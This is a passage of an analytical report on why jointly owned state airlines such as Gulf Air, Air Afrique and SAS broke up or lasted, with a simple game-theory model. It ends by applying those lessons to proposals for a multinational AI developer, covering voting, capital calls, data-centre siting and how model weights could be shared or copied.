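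Dubai also showed the member states that a Gulf government could build an international airline on its own. Dubai's population was small, but it could attract passengers changing planes on the way between Europe and Asia. Qatar and Abu Dhabi could do the same, and both had more oil or gas money than Dubai.

### Qatar starts its own airline

By early 1994 two of the owners had airlines that competed with Gulf Air. Oman Air was flying the profitable route to India, and Qatar Airways began flying to Dubai on 20 January 1994 at fares well below Gulf Air's, according to *Gulf Air to face new airlines*, a report in the Middle Eastern business magazine MEED. Bahrain called a meeting of the owners the following month. It denied that it was planning its own airline.

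The 1978 agreement did not clearly prohibit Qatar's new airline. It gave Gulf Air exclusive rights to regular flights between the member states and to other countries, but it also required those states to consider Gulf Air's interests when they granted rights to any other company. A government could read this as permission to have a second airline. Qatar also stayed a shareholder for another eight years. Like UTA at Air Afrique, it could gain more by taking the joint airline's passengers than it lost as an owner.

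Gulf Air was not failing when Qatar did this. It had made money in 1991 and 1992, when many airlines were losing money, and in 1993 it was planning a $2.2 billion expansion. But it lost $159 million in 1995, and by 1997 it owed more than $1 billion and was selling 17 aircraft. Abu Dhabi, the richest owner, was willing to invest more in return for a larger stake, but the four owners still held equal shares in 2002.

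### The owners leave, 2002 to 2007

Gulf Air lost $98.1 million in 2000 and $132.3 million in 2001. In May 2001 its four owners together put in $159.2 million, and in April 2002 management asked for another $272.5 million. Qatar's quarter of that would have been about $68 million, and Gulf Air was competing with Qatar's own airline.

The board met in Abu Dhabi on 29 May 2002, and Qatar withdrew. The other three governments agreed to contribute $27 million each, less than a third of the requested total. MEED's *Qatar exits Gulf Air* (2002) reports that they would consider compensating Qatar for its stake "in view of the company's general situation". Gulf Air had debts of more than $800 million, so the stake may not have been worth much. That December the three governments contributed $238 million, so they eventually provided most of what management had wanted.

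| Owner | Its own airline | Withdrawal announced | Bahrain's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Qatar Airways, flying from 1994 | May 2002 | 33.3% |
| Abu Dhabi | Etihad, flying from 2003 | September 2005 | 50% |
| Oman | Oman Air, flying from 1993 | May 2007 | 100% |

Hogan was the first airline professional to run Gulf Air. He told MEED (*Last chance saloon*, 2002) that it was "very difficult to have a defined strategy" with four state owners. His recovery plan worked for a while, and Gulf Air made a profit of about $4 million in 2004, its first since 1997.

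On 13 September 2005 Abu Dhabi announced that it would withdraw from Gulf Air over six months. MEED's *Abu Dhabi calls time on Gulf Air* (2005) describes the emirate as the pivotal shareholder because of its wealth. Gulf Air had just recovered, so losses alone can't explain the decision. Abu Dhabi had launched its own airline, Etihad, in November 2003 and was spending $6.8 billion to expand its airport from about 5 million passengers a year to 20 million. It wanted an airline that would bring passengers to that airport, and Gulf Air also had to serve Bahrain and Muscat, Oman's capital.

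Gulf Air's management was publicly optimistic about losing its richest owner. A source close to the airline suggested that having fewer governments involved would simplify decisions, according to FlightGlobal's *Carrier says it will be business as usual for time being*. This was probably true, but it also left fewer governments to pay for the airline's next loss. Hogan left in 2006 to run Etihad.

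Oman had stayed longer because it depended more on Gulf Air for long-haul flights. Oman Air flew mainly regional routes. Gulf Air had kept Muscat as a second hub after closing its Abu Dhabi hub in 2006. By April 2007 Gulf Air was losing more than $1 million a day, and its new chief executive, André Dosé, announced that every flight would begin or end in Bahrain and that the airline would stop flying to several distant cities, including Singapore, Hong Kong and Sydney.

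The plan made commercial sense, because a second hub was expensive for such an airline to keep. But it also removed much of Oman's reason to keep paying. Oman withdrew on 5 May, and Oman Air began its own flights to London that November. Oman's withdrawal is the clearest case of the owners' disagreement over Bahrain as the hub. For most of the airline's history, the owners had avoided an open dispute by paying for several bases and building up their own airports.

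### What the leavers left behind

Gulf Air's rules made each departure expensive for the members who stayed. A member could leave on six months' notice after its first four years, and the others then divided its share equally. Only member states could buy shares from the airline, though each could pass up to 49 per cent of its shares to its own citizens. Norway sold its stake to private investors when it left SAS, but a government leaving Gulf Air could not sell to private investors from elsewhere. Bahrain's part of every $100 million that Gulf Air lost rose from $25 million with four owners to $50 million with two, and then to the full amount when Bahrain was the only owner left.

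Malaysia and Singapore had divided MSA all at once, and each kept part of a profitable business. Gulf Air could hardly have been split in the same way, because its owners did not want different parts of it. Qatar, Abu Dhabi and, later, Oman all wanted long-haul flights from their own capitals. Buying aircraft for these flights was easier than agreeing on how to divide Gulf Air's fleet, and the airline's debts gave them another reason not to ask for a share of the business.

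Money also mattered, because Qatar and Abu Dhabi could afford to run new airlines at a loss for years, whereas Bahrain had much less oil wealth. Oman fits this explanation less well, since it was much less rich than Qatar or Abu Dhabi and left only when Gulf Air was losing money quickly and closing the Muscat hub.

Bahrain also had trouble collecting what it thought Oman, its last partner, owed. The Saudi Gazette (2007) reported that analysts expected the transfer of Oman's shares and assets to take six months at most. About five years later, Gulf Business reported Gulf Air's claim that 117 million dinars, about $310 million, was still outstanding from Oman's withdrawal.

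Gulf Air survived as Bahrain's flag carrier. It cut 15 per cent of its staff in 2013 and now flies 46 aircraft to 65 destinations. Bahrain kept the hub and the headquarters, as Singapore and Kenya had done, but it is doubtful that this benefited Bahrain. Unlike Singapore, whose hub came with a growing international business, Bahrain was left with losses of $1 million a day and three former partners competing for the same passengers.

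## Why some joint airlines broke up and others lasted

Joint ownership of the five main airlines lasted from six years, at Malaysia-Singapore Airlines (MSA), to 72 years, at SAS.

| Airline | Owner states | Their shares | Host state | Incomes | Control of ticket money | Joint ownership | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East African Airways | 3 | A third each from 1970 | Kenya | Low, Kenya's highest | Local offices in each state, then Nairobi | 1946–1977 | Insolvency, then a long dispute over property |
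| Air Afrique | 10 to 12 | Equal, 6 to 7% each | Ivory Coast | Mostly low, Ivory Coast's and Gabon's higher | Headquarters | 1961–2002 | Two departures, later bankruptcy |
| SAS | 3 | 3:2:2 | Sweden (head office), Denmark (hub) | High and similar | SAS itself | 1946–2018 | Sale or cancellation of shares |
| MSA | 2 | 42.79% each | Singapore | Singapore's higher | Headquarters | 1966–1972 | Division by agreement |
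| Gulf Air | 4 | 25% each | Bahrain | Qatar's and Abu Dhabi's highest | Headquarters | 1974–2007 | Departure of three owners, one at a time |

The dates for SAS cover the years when all three states were owners. The columns on incomes and ticket money are rough. For example, Air Afrique and Gulf Air had agreements that promised free transfers of money, but their ticket offices may not always have paid headquarters on time.

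### When a member stays

A government has reason to stay in a joint airline if membership is worth at least as much as leaving. Membership brings a share of the profit and local benefits such as wages, maintenance contracts and direct flights, but the government also has to meet capital calls. Leaving gives it its outside option, minus the cost of leaving. It therefore stays if:

profit share + local benefits − capital calls ≥ outside option − cost of leaving

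All the amounts must cover the same period, so a one-off cost of leaving has to be spread over several years. Suppose a joint airline has three members and doesn't ask them for more capital this year.

| | Host | Each partner |
|---|---|---|
| Profit share | 10 | 10 |
| Local benefits | 60 | 10 |
| Value of staying | 70 | 20 |
| Value of going alone | 28 | 28 |
| Cost of leaving | 5 | 5 |
| Value of leaving | 23 | 23 |

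Both partners leave, because each gets 20 from the joint airline and would get 23 alone. This is wasteful, since the joint airline is worth 110 to the three members and three separate airlines would be worth only 69. The host could prevent the break-up by paying each partner at least 3. If it paid each of them 3, it would still have 64, nearly three times what it would get alone.

In cooperative game theory, the mathematical study of how groups form and divide their gains, a division that is stable in this way is in the "core", which means that no member or group of members could do better by leaving. The definition includes groups because two members may be able to leave together. If the two partners could run their own airline worth 60 after the costs of leaving, the host would have to pay them 20 in total instead of 6. Denmark and Norway made this kind of threat against Sweden in 1946.

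Sometimes no payment between members can hold a joint airline together. Suppose the host could also run an airline with either partner, worth 85 to the two of them. To stay, the three possible pairs would then need 60, 85 and 85, or 230 in total. Each member belongs to two pairs, so any division of the joint airline's 110 gives the pairs a total of only 220. The core is then empty, meaning that some pair can always do better by leaving. The real joint airlines probably didn't have this problem, since their members mostly left one at a time.

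A break-up can also make everyone better off. If going alone were worth 42 to each member, three separate airlines would together be worth 111 after the costs of leaving, slightly more than the joint one. MSA may have been close to this situation, because both successors did well at first.

The breakup of East African Airways probably did not benefit its member states. Fadugba reported in 1985 that some officials in the region privately thought their indebted national airlines would be better off inside a multinational one. Air Tanzania was flying only regional routes, because technical problems had grounded two Boeing jets soon after it leased them in 1979. The International Monetary Fund considered Uganda Airlines an "economic liability".

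### Why the hosts did not pay enough

Real hosts had to agree on the figures before they could make the seemingly easy decision in the example, where the host gives up 6 to save 47. A host has a strong incentive to say that its local benefits are worth 15 instead of 60, and its partners can't check this in the airline's accounts. In East Africa, even a mediator took years to establish the figures.

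Members who agree on the figures can still disagree about the payment, because any total between 6 and 47 would leave all three at least as well off as they would be if they separated.

The host's government also receives only part of the benefits. Most of the 60 goes to mechanics, hotels and other local businesses. If the government collects a fifth of the 60 in tax, it gets 12, plus 10 from its profit share. It can easily afford to pay 6 out of that 22, but paying 20 would leave it with 2.

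A promise to pay every year is also hard to enforce. A partner that gives up its plans for a national airline has a worse alternative if it leaves, so the host could later pay it less. The partners can break promises too, as Tanzania and Uganda did when they held back ticket money. The problem also arises in airlines with only one state owner. Fadugba writes that a dispute over taking earnings out of the country led to the dissolution in 1982 of Sierra Leone's national airline, which was owned by one government and a foreign airline.

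SAS compensated Norway partly with workshops, which were harder to take back than a yearly payment. Gulf Air's owners also shared out some facilities, but Abu Dhabi and Qatar still wanted long-haul flights from their own airports.

Prestige increases the payment a partner needs. If having its own airline is worth an extra 15 to each partner, the host has to pay each of them 18 instead of 3. In the example, the host could still afford this, since it would keep 34. But money may be a poor substitute for prestige, since a yearly payment from Kenya would hardly have given Tanzanians an airline they thought of as their own.

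### Staying without paying

The condition for staying explains why states left joint airlines better than it explains why Air Afrique ended, because most of Air Afrique's last member states neither left nor paid what the airline asked for.

Suppose a government values the airline's survival at 20 and is asked to put in 10 more in capital. It thinks its payment would raise the chance of survival from 40 to 60 per cent. Paying would therefore cost it 10 for an average gain of 4. The government keeps its money even though it wants the airline to survive, and if the other owners do the same, the airline fails.

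With fewer owners, each payment matters more. If the airline would certainly fail without one government's money but had a 90 per cent chance of surviving with it, paying would be worth 18. The SAS owners were closer to this case in 1961, because each could expect the other two to pay.

### Hubs, jobs and prestige

Disputes over the hub seem to explain the breakup of East African Airways well, and also Oman's departure from Gulf Air. But Norway and Sweden stayed in SAS for decades while Copenhagen was its main hub, and Gabon left Air Afrique even though it had gained the regional headquarters. A country will probably accept a foreign hub more easily if its passengers can change planes there without a long detour, as Norwegians could in Copenhagen, and if the country gets something else in return.

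Jobs were a serious grievance for Malaysia at MSA and for Cameroon at Air Afrique. But East African Airways shared jobs evenly among its three states and still collapsed.

A desire for national prestige could explain why Ghana left the West African Airways Corporation (WAAC), but not why eleven newly independent states chose to found Air Afrique together. States also needed money to act on that desire. Fadugba notes that Sierra Leone and the Gambia, the smallest members of WAAC, could never afford to own airlines outright. In 1961 British United Airways held 70 per cent of Sierra Leone's airline. Prestige is a risky explanation in any case, because almost any departure can look like national pride afterwards.

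### Incomes, numbers and hostility

Unequal incomes seem to explain much of what happened at Gulf Air, whose two richest owners left first. But Ivory Coast, one of the richer members of Air Afrique, stayed with much poorer ones until the end. Ivory Coast hosted the headquarters, so wealth may make a partner more likely to leave mainly when another state is the host. Singapore doesn't fit this idea well, because it was both the richer partner and the host but was still keen to separate.

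Research on companies is also mixed. A 2017 study by Meschi and colleagues, cited in Konara, Stone and Mohr's *Explaining alternative termination modes of international joint ventures*, found that joint ventures were more likely to end when one partner was financially much stronger. The University of New Hampshire's *Akdeniz Examines How Globalization Gaps Can Make or Break International Partnerships* (2025) describes a study of 24,957 joint ventures in more than 50 countries, which found that differences between the partners' countries can help if they encourage learning and co-operation. But that study measured how open the countries were to the world, not how rich they were.

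Having many owners made Air Afrique harder to rescue, but the number of owners doesn't predict how long the joint airlines lasted. MSA had two main owners and lasted six years, while Air Afrique had ten or more and lasted about forty.

Konara and colleagues studied 459 joint ventures in China and found that each extra partner raised the rate at which the foreign company bought out the others by about 50 per cent. The number of partners had no clear effect on how often the foreign company sold its stake. They also cite a 2012 study by Chung and Beamish, in which ventures with more partners were less likely to end before their structure first changed, but more likely to end afterwards. Gulf Air fits that pattern, since it kept all four owners for 28 years and then lost three in five years. Air Afrique fits it less well, because after two members left in the 1970s, the others stayed for another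 quarter of a century.

Bad relations between owner states make disputes about money harder to settle, but a joint airline can also run out of money when its owners get along. Political hostility clearly harmed East African Airways. Fadugba also blames politics for the end of Central African Airways, which dissolved soon after the federation of its three owner territories broke up in 1963. But Malaysia and Singapore agreed to share an airline less than a year after Malaysia expelled Singapore, and Air Afrique went bankrupt without any comparable hostility among its members.

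### Growing outside options

The best explanation for why owners left joint airlines that were still working is that their alternatives were improving. Singapore had a growing international business, Cameroon had a busy airport and a French partner, and Qatar and Abu Dhabi had the money to build airlines of their own. All three owners that left Gulf Air already had another airline when they left. This makes the explanation more convincing, because it would be circular to infer that Qatar had a good alternative only from the fact that it left.

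Norway is the main exception, since it stayed in SAS long after oil had made it rich enough to leave. The benefits of having its own airline may have been too small to justify the cost of starting again.

Tanzania and Uganda do not fit the explanation well, because neither had a good replacement for East African Airways. Kenya had one, and it also had the airline's hub. A joint airline can therefore fail even if most of its members have little to gain from splitting up.

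### Two airlines with one owner

African state airlines could fail even without quarrels between governments, as Nigeria Airways and Ghana Airways did. Both had British minority shareholders at first, but each later had a single state owner. Nigeria Airways shut down in 2003 and Ghana Airways in 2004, soon after Air Afrique closed.

Ghana had its own airline but too few passengers for it. According to Fadugba, Ghana Airways replaced its ageing VC10 with a larger DC-10 in 1983, but had so little traffic and such heavy loan payments that it leased the plane to a Caribbean airline for two days a week. A joint airline could have flown the plane on another member's route on those days.

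Nigeria Airways had a much bigger market, carrying 2.1 million passengers in 1986, nearly three times as many as Air Afrique carried in 1985. But Amankwah-Amoah describes many of the same faults. Nigeria Airways had about 500 employees per aircraft in 1987, close to Air Afrique's 560 in the mid-1980s. It was also the only one of the 125 airlines in an international clearing house for bills between carriers to be suspended for not paying its debts. More than $400 million disappeared from its accounts between 1983 and 1999.

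The Nigerian government also kept fares low. A one-way economy ticket from Lagos to London or Paris cost $337, while a flight of about the same length from Abidjan cost $762. Air Afrique's owners had to agree on many things, but the airline could charge the higher Abidjan fare.

Amankwah-Amoah attributes all three failures to a "liability of domestic support". Subsidies and protection let managers put off reforms and ignore complaints, and passengers switched to other airlines when they could. This is plausible, but the study looks only at airlines that failed. Singapore Airlines also had a state owner and prospered, perhaps because the prime minister had told its staff he would close it if it made no profit. An owner's willingness to refuse money may matter more than whether the owner is a government.

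Joint ownership therefore can't fully explain Air Afrique's collapse, because a single government could also overstaff an airline and leave its bills unpaid.

### How long company joint ventures last

Companies have formed thousands of international joint ventures, so there are far more of them to study than joint airlines. *Innocents Abroad* (2014), an article about failures of international joint ventures, puts the share that end at between 30 and 70 per cent. The range is probably wide because studies follow ventures for different lengths of time and use different definitions of an ending.

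Mata and Portugal (2010), in *The Instability of Joint Ventures*, followed 2,234 ventures formed in Portugal between 1983 and 1999. Foreign owners held 10 to 90 per cent of each.

| Years after formation | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventures still jointly owned | 75% | 48% | 34% | 16% | 8% |

Four of the five main joint airlines lasted more than thirty years, so they look very durable compared with the ventures in Portugal. But the typical venture there had only about 14 employees, while Air Afrique had thousands, and larger ventures were less likely to close. Governments can also keep an airline going through losses that a private company would not accept.

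Mata and Portugal count a joint venture as ended when one partner buys out the others, even if the business continues. By that definition, Gulf Air ended as a joint venture in 2007, although it still flies. They also found that a partner with a larger share was more likely to take full control. Gulf Air's equal shares may have prevented a useful shift towards control by one partner, because Abu Dhabi had offered to invest more in return for a larger stake.

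The risk that a Portuguese joint venture would close, or that its foreign partner would buy it out, fell at first and then rose after five or six years. Mata and Portugal take this as evidence that partners learn from each other until they no longer need the venture, which is much like having a growing outside option. But the statistical evidence for the later rise is fairly weak, and buy-outs by Portuguese partners showed no such rise.

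Closures and buy-outs also have different causes. Mata and Portugal found in *The Termination of International Joint Ventures* that a venture's size affected its chance of closing but not its chance of a buy-out. The chance of a buy-out depended partly on how the partners first divided the shares.

*The impact of joint venture status on the longevity of Japanese stakes* (Hennart, Kim and Zeng, 1998) compared joint and single ownership across 355 Japanese investments in American manufacturers. Japanese companies were more likely to sell a stake in a joint venture than a business they owned outright, but joint ventures were no more likely to be liquidated. The pattern is broadly similar for airlines. Joint ownership led to more changes of owner, but airlines with one owner could close just as the jointly owned Air Afrique did.

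Dhanaraj and Beamish (2004), in *Effect of equity ownership on the survival of international joint ventures*, studied 12,984 overseas subsidiaries. Those in which the foreign investor held less than 20 per cent had very high failure rates, while those in which it held more than 80 per cent did about as well as wholly owned ones. Every state in Air Afrique held well under 20 per cent, yet most stayed for decades. Membership also brought them flights and jobs, which a company would not get from a small stake in a foreign factory.

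Some of the survival rates in this research should be treated with caution. Only 24 per cent of the Chinese ventures that Konara and colleagues studied had ended, 62 of them through a sale by the foreign partner and 48 through a buy-out. But they tracked what happened to each venture through news reports, which may have missed small closures. They also excluded 61 ventures that already had a dissolution date in their database. The true share that ended was therefore probably higher.

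### Few cases and changing markets

Five airlines are too few to separate seven possible causes. SAS had rich owners, fixed shares and reliable courts. No airline in the table had the same shares and courts but poor owners, so we can't tell from these cases how SAS would have done in East Africa.

The five are also the best-known cases, which probably makes joint airlines look more durable than they are. Alliance Air, which South African Airways ran with Tanzania and Uganda, is much less well known and lasted only from 1995 to 2000. It needed $420,000 a month to keep its long-haul flights going, and South African Airways would pay its 40 per cent only if the others paid the rest. Adding it to the five lowers the average period of joint ownership from about 37 years to 31. Counting plans that never produced an airline would lower the average further. The Pan-Arab Airline, which the Arab League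 discussed around 1960, seems to be one example.

The market also changed while these airlines were operating. Norway could rely on other carriers when it left SAS in 2018, but Tanzania and Uganda didn't have that option in 1977. The SAS agreement may have been better than the East African one, but the two ended differently partly because they ended at different times.

### A new joint airline in the Sahel

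In April 2026 Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, which were all among Air Afrique's owners when it went bankrupt, signed an agreement to set up a new joint airline. Travel News Africa's *Sahel Alliance Seals Landmark Agreement for Shared Regional Carrier* reports that supporters hope to spread the costs and fill more seats than three struggling national airlines could. The countries are landlocked and have small markets, so the economic case is much the same as for Air Afrique.

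However, Burkina Faso is keeping Air Burkina, and Mali and Niger are preparing their own national airlines. Africa Briefing's *Niger plans two airlines to boost regional travel* describes Niger's national and regional airlines as parts of the same plan. The joint airline could therefore have to compete with its owners' national airlines, as Gulf Air did with Qatar Airways.

These outside options are weak for now, since Air Burkina has struggled financially for years and the other two airlines are not yet flying. The three governments are also political allies. A government therefore seems less likely to leave early than to fail to pay its share when the joint airline needs more capital, because three small treasuries may soon have four airlines to support.

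## What the airline record implies for a joint commercial AI project

The joint airlines suggest what governments would quarrel about if they jointly owned an AI developer. They are a weaker guide to how the quarrels would end, because an AI developer would be more valuable than an airline and its main assets would be easier to take than aircraft.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A developer makes one by running a learning program over huge amounts of data on thousands of specialised chips. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes. Training produces the model weights, billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. The weights are computer files, so a thief or a departing partner could copy them, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Commercial developers earn much of their money by selling access to models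 that run in data centres.

### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete plan comes from the philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964.

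The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build the models, and would ban frontier training outside the project. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. The last column of this table assumes countries with reserved equity pay nothing and everyone else pays in proportion.

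| Holder | Equity | Share of a $1 trillion cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | $578 billion |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | $167 billion |
| Later members, including companies | 23% | $256 billion |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | none |

The United States could settle most questions alone, because most need only a simple majority of votes, and votes are allotted in proportion to equity. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles to train into it, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

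The requirement that six founders agree matters more than it seems to, because companies can buy equity but can't vote. If the founders were the only voters, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 78 per cent, and would pass the two-thirds test alone. MacAskill's draft treaty leaves out the six-founder requirement, so the allies would have no protection if votes were counted this way. If the test is instead two-thirds of all equity, the nine founders together have 67 per cent, so almost any one of them could block a major decision until later members joined.

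Budgets and capital calls are not on the treaty's list of major decisions. The airlines' owners quarrelled over money more than almost anything else, and under the treaty one owner could apparently decide how much every owner must pay. Intelsat's early rules were less one-sided, since some budget decisions needed allied votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

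MacAskill's proposal does include some physical checks on the United States. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them so that only six founders acting together could unlock them.

The project could do this with Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method in cryptography. Two points fix a straight line, and six points fix a polynomial curve of degree five. The project could set the decryption key as the height where such a curve crosses the vertical axis, and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six founders could then work out the curve and find the key, while five would learn nothing about the key.

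This protects weights better in storage than in use. A data centre normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so whoever controls the building may be able to copy them. The United States might also find it hard to accept that the six founders need not include it.

The draft has rules for joining but none for leaving or for dividing the property. The members would have to replace its interim terms within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. MacAskill is tentative about the whole scheme and calls the details "almost certainly off-base".

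### Bostrom's shareholders and the middle powers

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes wide share ownership instead of a treaty. One or more AI companies sell shares to people, funds and governments around the world, and the host government regulates them but promises not to nationalise them. In one version, a single American company has several classes of shares with different voting rights, and no foreign country can hold more than about 20 per cent.

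This model looks much like SAS AB after 2001, with the host's promise added. It needs no new treaty and little public money, and Bostrom regards the present AI industry as a partial version of it already. Its weak point is the promise, since a government that thought AGI was close would have strong reasons to break it. Bostrom suggests putting some data centres abroad and making those in the United States depend on signed messages from other countries. With nine countries, for example, a data centre might run only while at least four sent their messages. Shutting it down would take six countries withholding their messages, so no single country could do it. Bostrom offers the model tentatively, as an option to compare with others.

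Other plans leave the United States out. They come from middle powers, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines as places that have no frontier developer but can still influence how companies use their models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 and the European Union 5. It argues that middle powers could still build competitive models by pooling their chips and researchers. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues more modestly that these countries can't match the United States or China in every part of the industry but need enough capacity to still have a choice.

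*Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) proposes the plan closest to a joint airline. Countries such as Canada, Japan, France and Sweden would each name a national company or laboratory. Together these would form a Public AI Company to train large models, share chips and sell access under one brand. Each national body would adapt the models to its own language and run them in local data centres. Tan and colleagues would start with as few as two laboratories and a team of ten, which could build a first product on existing open models in three months with about $150,000 of computing time. That product would be far less capable than the most advanced models.

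In December 2026 seven European states launched a joint laboratory, the European Future AI Lab (EFAI), which is a non-profit and so only partly comparable to an airline. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026) reports that it combines public computing time with €800 million of private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the initial funding as more than €1 billion and the expected start of work as the second quarter of 2027. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* describes an earlier plan by France, Germany and the European Commission that was to launch early in 2026. If EFAI grew out of that plan, it is already about a year late.

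MacAskill and Bostrom do not discuss joint airlines, and Tan and colleagues mention SAS only as an example of a flag carrier. The comparisons that follow are this report's own inferences from the airline cases.

### Data centres as hubs

Airline hubs brought their hosts wages, maintenance contracts and connecting passengers. A data centre brings few permanent jobs for its cost, and many people don't want to live near one. The American government might therefore want half of the project's chips at home while some American towns refused to take them. The airlines struggled to settle how much the host should pay its partners, and an AI project might also have to pay the host's citizens.

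A national government would still have a good reason to want the site, because hosting brings control. When East African Airways failed, each state kept what was on its territory, and Kenya had most of it. A state that hosted half the project's chips could likewise keep them if the project failed.

Dividing the project's sites among the member countries should cost less than dividing an airline hub, because an AI service doesn't need to bring its customers together in one place, as an airline does for connecting flights. One country could train the models and others could run them for users. But the largest training runs need many chips with very fast links between them. If the members insisted on sites of equal size, none might be big enough to train the project's best model.

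The European Union may face this problem with its own data centres. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) reports a plan to spend €10 billion on seven of them, an average of about €1.4 billion each. Fewer, larger sites might train better models but please fewer governments. SAS faced a similar trade-off, and kept workshops in three countries to win Norway's consent.

### Research posts and national models

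Research posts would probably cause more trouble than ordinary jobs, because there are few of them and the people in them learn how to build the next model. Tan and colleagues oppose permanent national quotas for contributions. Air Afrique's experience supports this, since hiring by nationality left it with incompetent staff it could hardly dismiss. But a government whose citizens got none of the posts would gain little expertise, which was one of Norway's complaints in 1949.

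*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a middle course, a partnership between the United States and its allies. One of its analogies is the Joint Strike Fighter, an American-led military aircraft programme in which a single lead contractor shares out work to companies in the participating countries. This gives partners some work without letting them choose the lead contractor's staff.

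The host country could also keep partners' citizens out of the most valuable work. Malaysians needed work permits for many jobs at an airline their government half controlled. In a joint AI project, a security rule could similarly bar a Dutch or Korean researcher from a model their government had helped pay for. European AI Forum's *EAIF newsletter* (2026) cites an American directive restricting foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

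Abecassis and colleagues point out that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who have moved away, such as someone born in France who works in California, so it is better evidence of how many researchers middle powers might persuade to come home than of how many they already have.

National AI models are the closest equivalent to flag carriers. Fortune (2026) describes countries from Canada to the United Arab Emirates backing "sovereign AI" systems, and reports an alliance between Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Legal pressure from the rule on traffic rights helped to create national airlines. No similar rule obliges a country to have its own AI company, but fear of losing access to foreign models may have much the same effect.

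Tan and colleagues would let each member keep its own national AI company. This would give governments something to show their voters, but it would also give each member an alternative if it wanted to leave. All three owners that left Gulf Air already had another airline. A national company that only adapts the joint models threatens the project less than one that can train its own, but a government under pressure from its own engineers may want its company to start training models.

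### Capital calls

A frontier project would need new capital much more often than an airline, because each generation of models needs more or newer chips. Under MacAskill's plan, if the smaller founders split their part of a $1 trillion training run equally, each would pay about $21 billion. This is around 8 per cent of New Zealand's annual output, so the founders would presumably pay according to the size of their economies. Equal shares limited Air Afrique's capital to what its poorest members could afford.

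The trillion-dollar forecast may be too high. Tan and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if trends continue. Costs might then have to rise several hundredfold in three years to reach $1 trillion by 2030. States would be less likely to refuse to pay smaller bills, though Air Afrique's owners often failed to pay quite small ones.

EFAI's private partners commit €160 million a year, which is modest by comparison. Its public contribution, supercomputer time, is more vulnerable to a dispute because each machine stays on its owner's territory, and the government or its laboratory has to provide the promised hours every month. A minister could give priority to national users without announcing a breach of the agreement. Tanzania and Uganda had the same kind of power over East African Airways' ticket money.

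### What a member could take with it

If the members fell out, some of the property would be harder to keep together than an airline's fleet.

| | Joint airline | Joint AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Main equipment | Aircraft, useful for decades | Chips, outdated within a few years |
| What a leaver could copy | Very little | Weights and training methods |
| What governments control | Traffic rights | Electricity, building permits and chip exports |
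| What departing staff know | How to fly and repair aircraft | How to train better models |
| Result if a member leaves | A new competitor | A new competitor and possibly a security threat |

An AI project could be easier to break up than a jointly owned airline because its model weights can be copied. Malaysia and Singapore had to decide who got each of 22 aircraft, but every member of an AI project could leave with a full set of weights. This would be fair in one sense but dangerous, because a member might sell its copy, lose it to thieves or remove its safeguards. Dividing the weights, as MacAskill suggests, prevents this because a departing member has nothing it can use alone. But it also means the members can't share out the project's main asset if they separate.

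Staff who left a joint AI project might take much of its value with them, even without the model weights. Better methods of training and running models have contributed a good deal to recent progress, and many of those methods are in researchers' heads. About half the staff of Malaysia's new airline in 1972 came from the joint airline, but they still needed aircraft. Departing AI researchers would similarly need chips, and Abecassis and colleagues think the concentration of chips in two countries helps to shut mid-sized economies out of independent work at the frontier.

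A calculation with invented figures shows how the two effects work together. Suppose better methods make each chip four times as effective every year, and everyone knows the latest methods. Each figure is the number of chips multiplied by their effectiveness.

| | This year | Next year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project, 100 chips | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Leaver with 25 chips | 25 | 100 | 400 |
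| Leaver with 1 chip | 1 | 4 | 16 |

A former member with a quarter as many chips as the project stays one year behind it, and one with a hundredth as many stays more than three years behind. Both would fall further behind if the project kept its new methods secret. Algorithmic progress therefore helps a departing member most if it already has a lot of chips, and the United States has far more than any other likely member.

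The United States would then be both the host and the member with the best alternative to staying, as Singapore was at Malaysia-Singapore Airlines. It would have reason to stay only if the project provided something it lacked, such as chip-making machines from the Netherlands or money from its allies. MacAskill lists both as reasons for it to join, but they would be weaker reasons to stay once it had bought the machines and trained the model. If it left, the smaller founders could be left behind as Bahrain was when the other owners quit Gulf Air, though Bahrain at least kept the airline.

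MacAskill's ban on training outside the project is meant to remove this option. Air Afrique's members also promised it their international traffic, but still let in charter companies that took its passengers. A secret training run would be harder to notice than a charter flight. The draft treaty requires permission for training runs above 10²⁷ operations. If methods improved as fast as in the example, a model that needed that many operations this year would need a quarter as many next year, and a member could train it without permission. The project could lower the limit, but would have to keep lowering it as methods improved.

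### Security and speed

No airline could threaten the governments that owned it, but *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global AI project could become powerful compared with any single member state. Members would then be bargaining over much more than the usual profits and jobs. MacAskill argues that countries left out of AGI development risk "total disempowerment".

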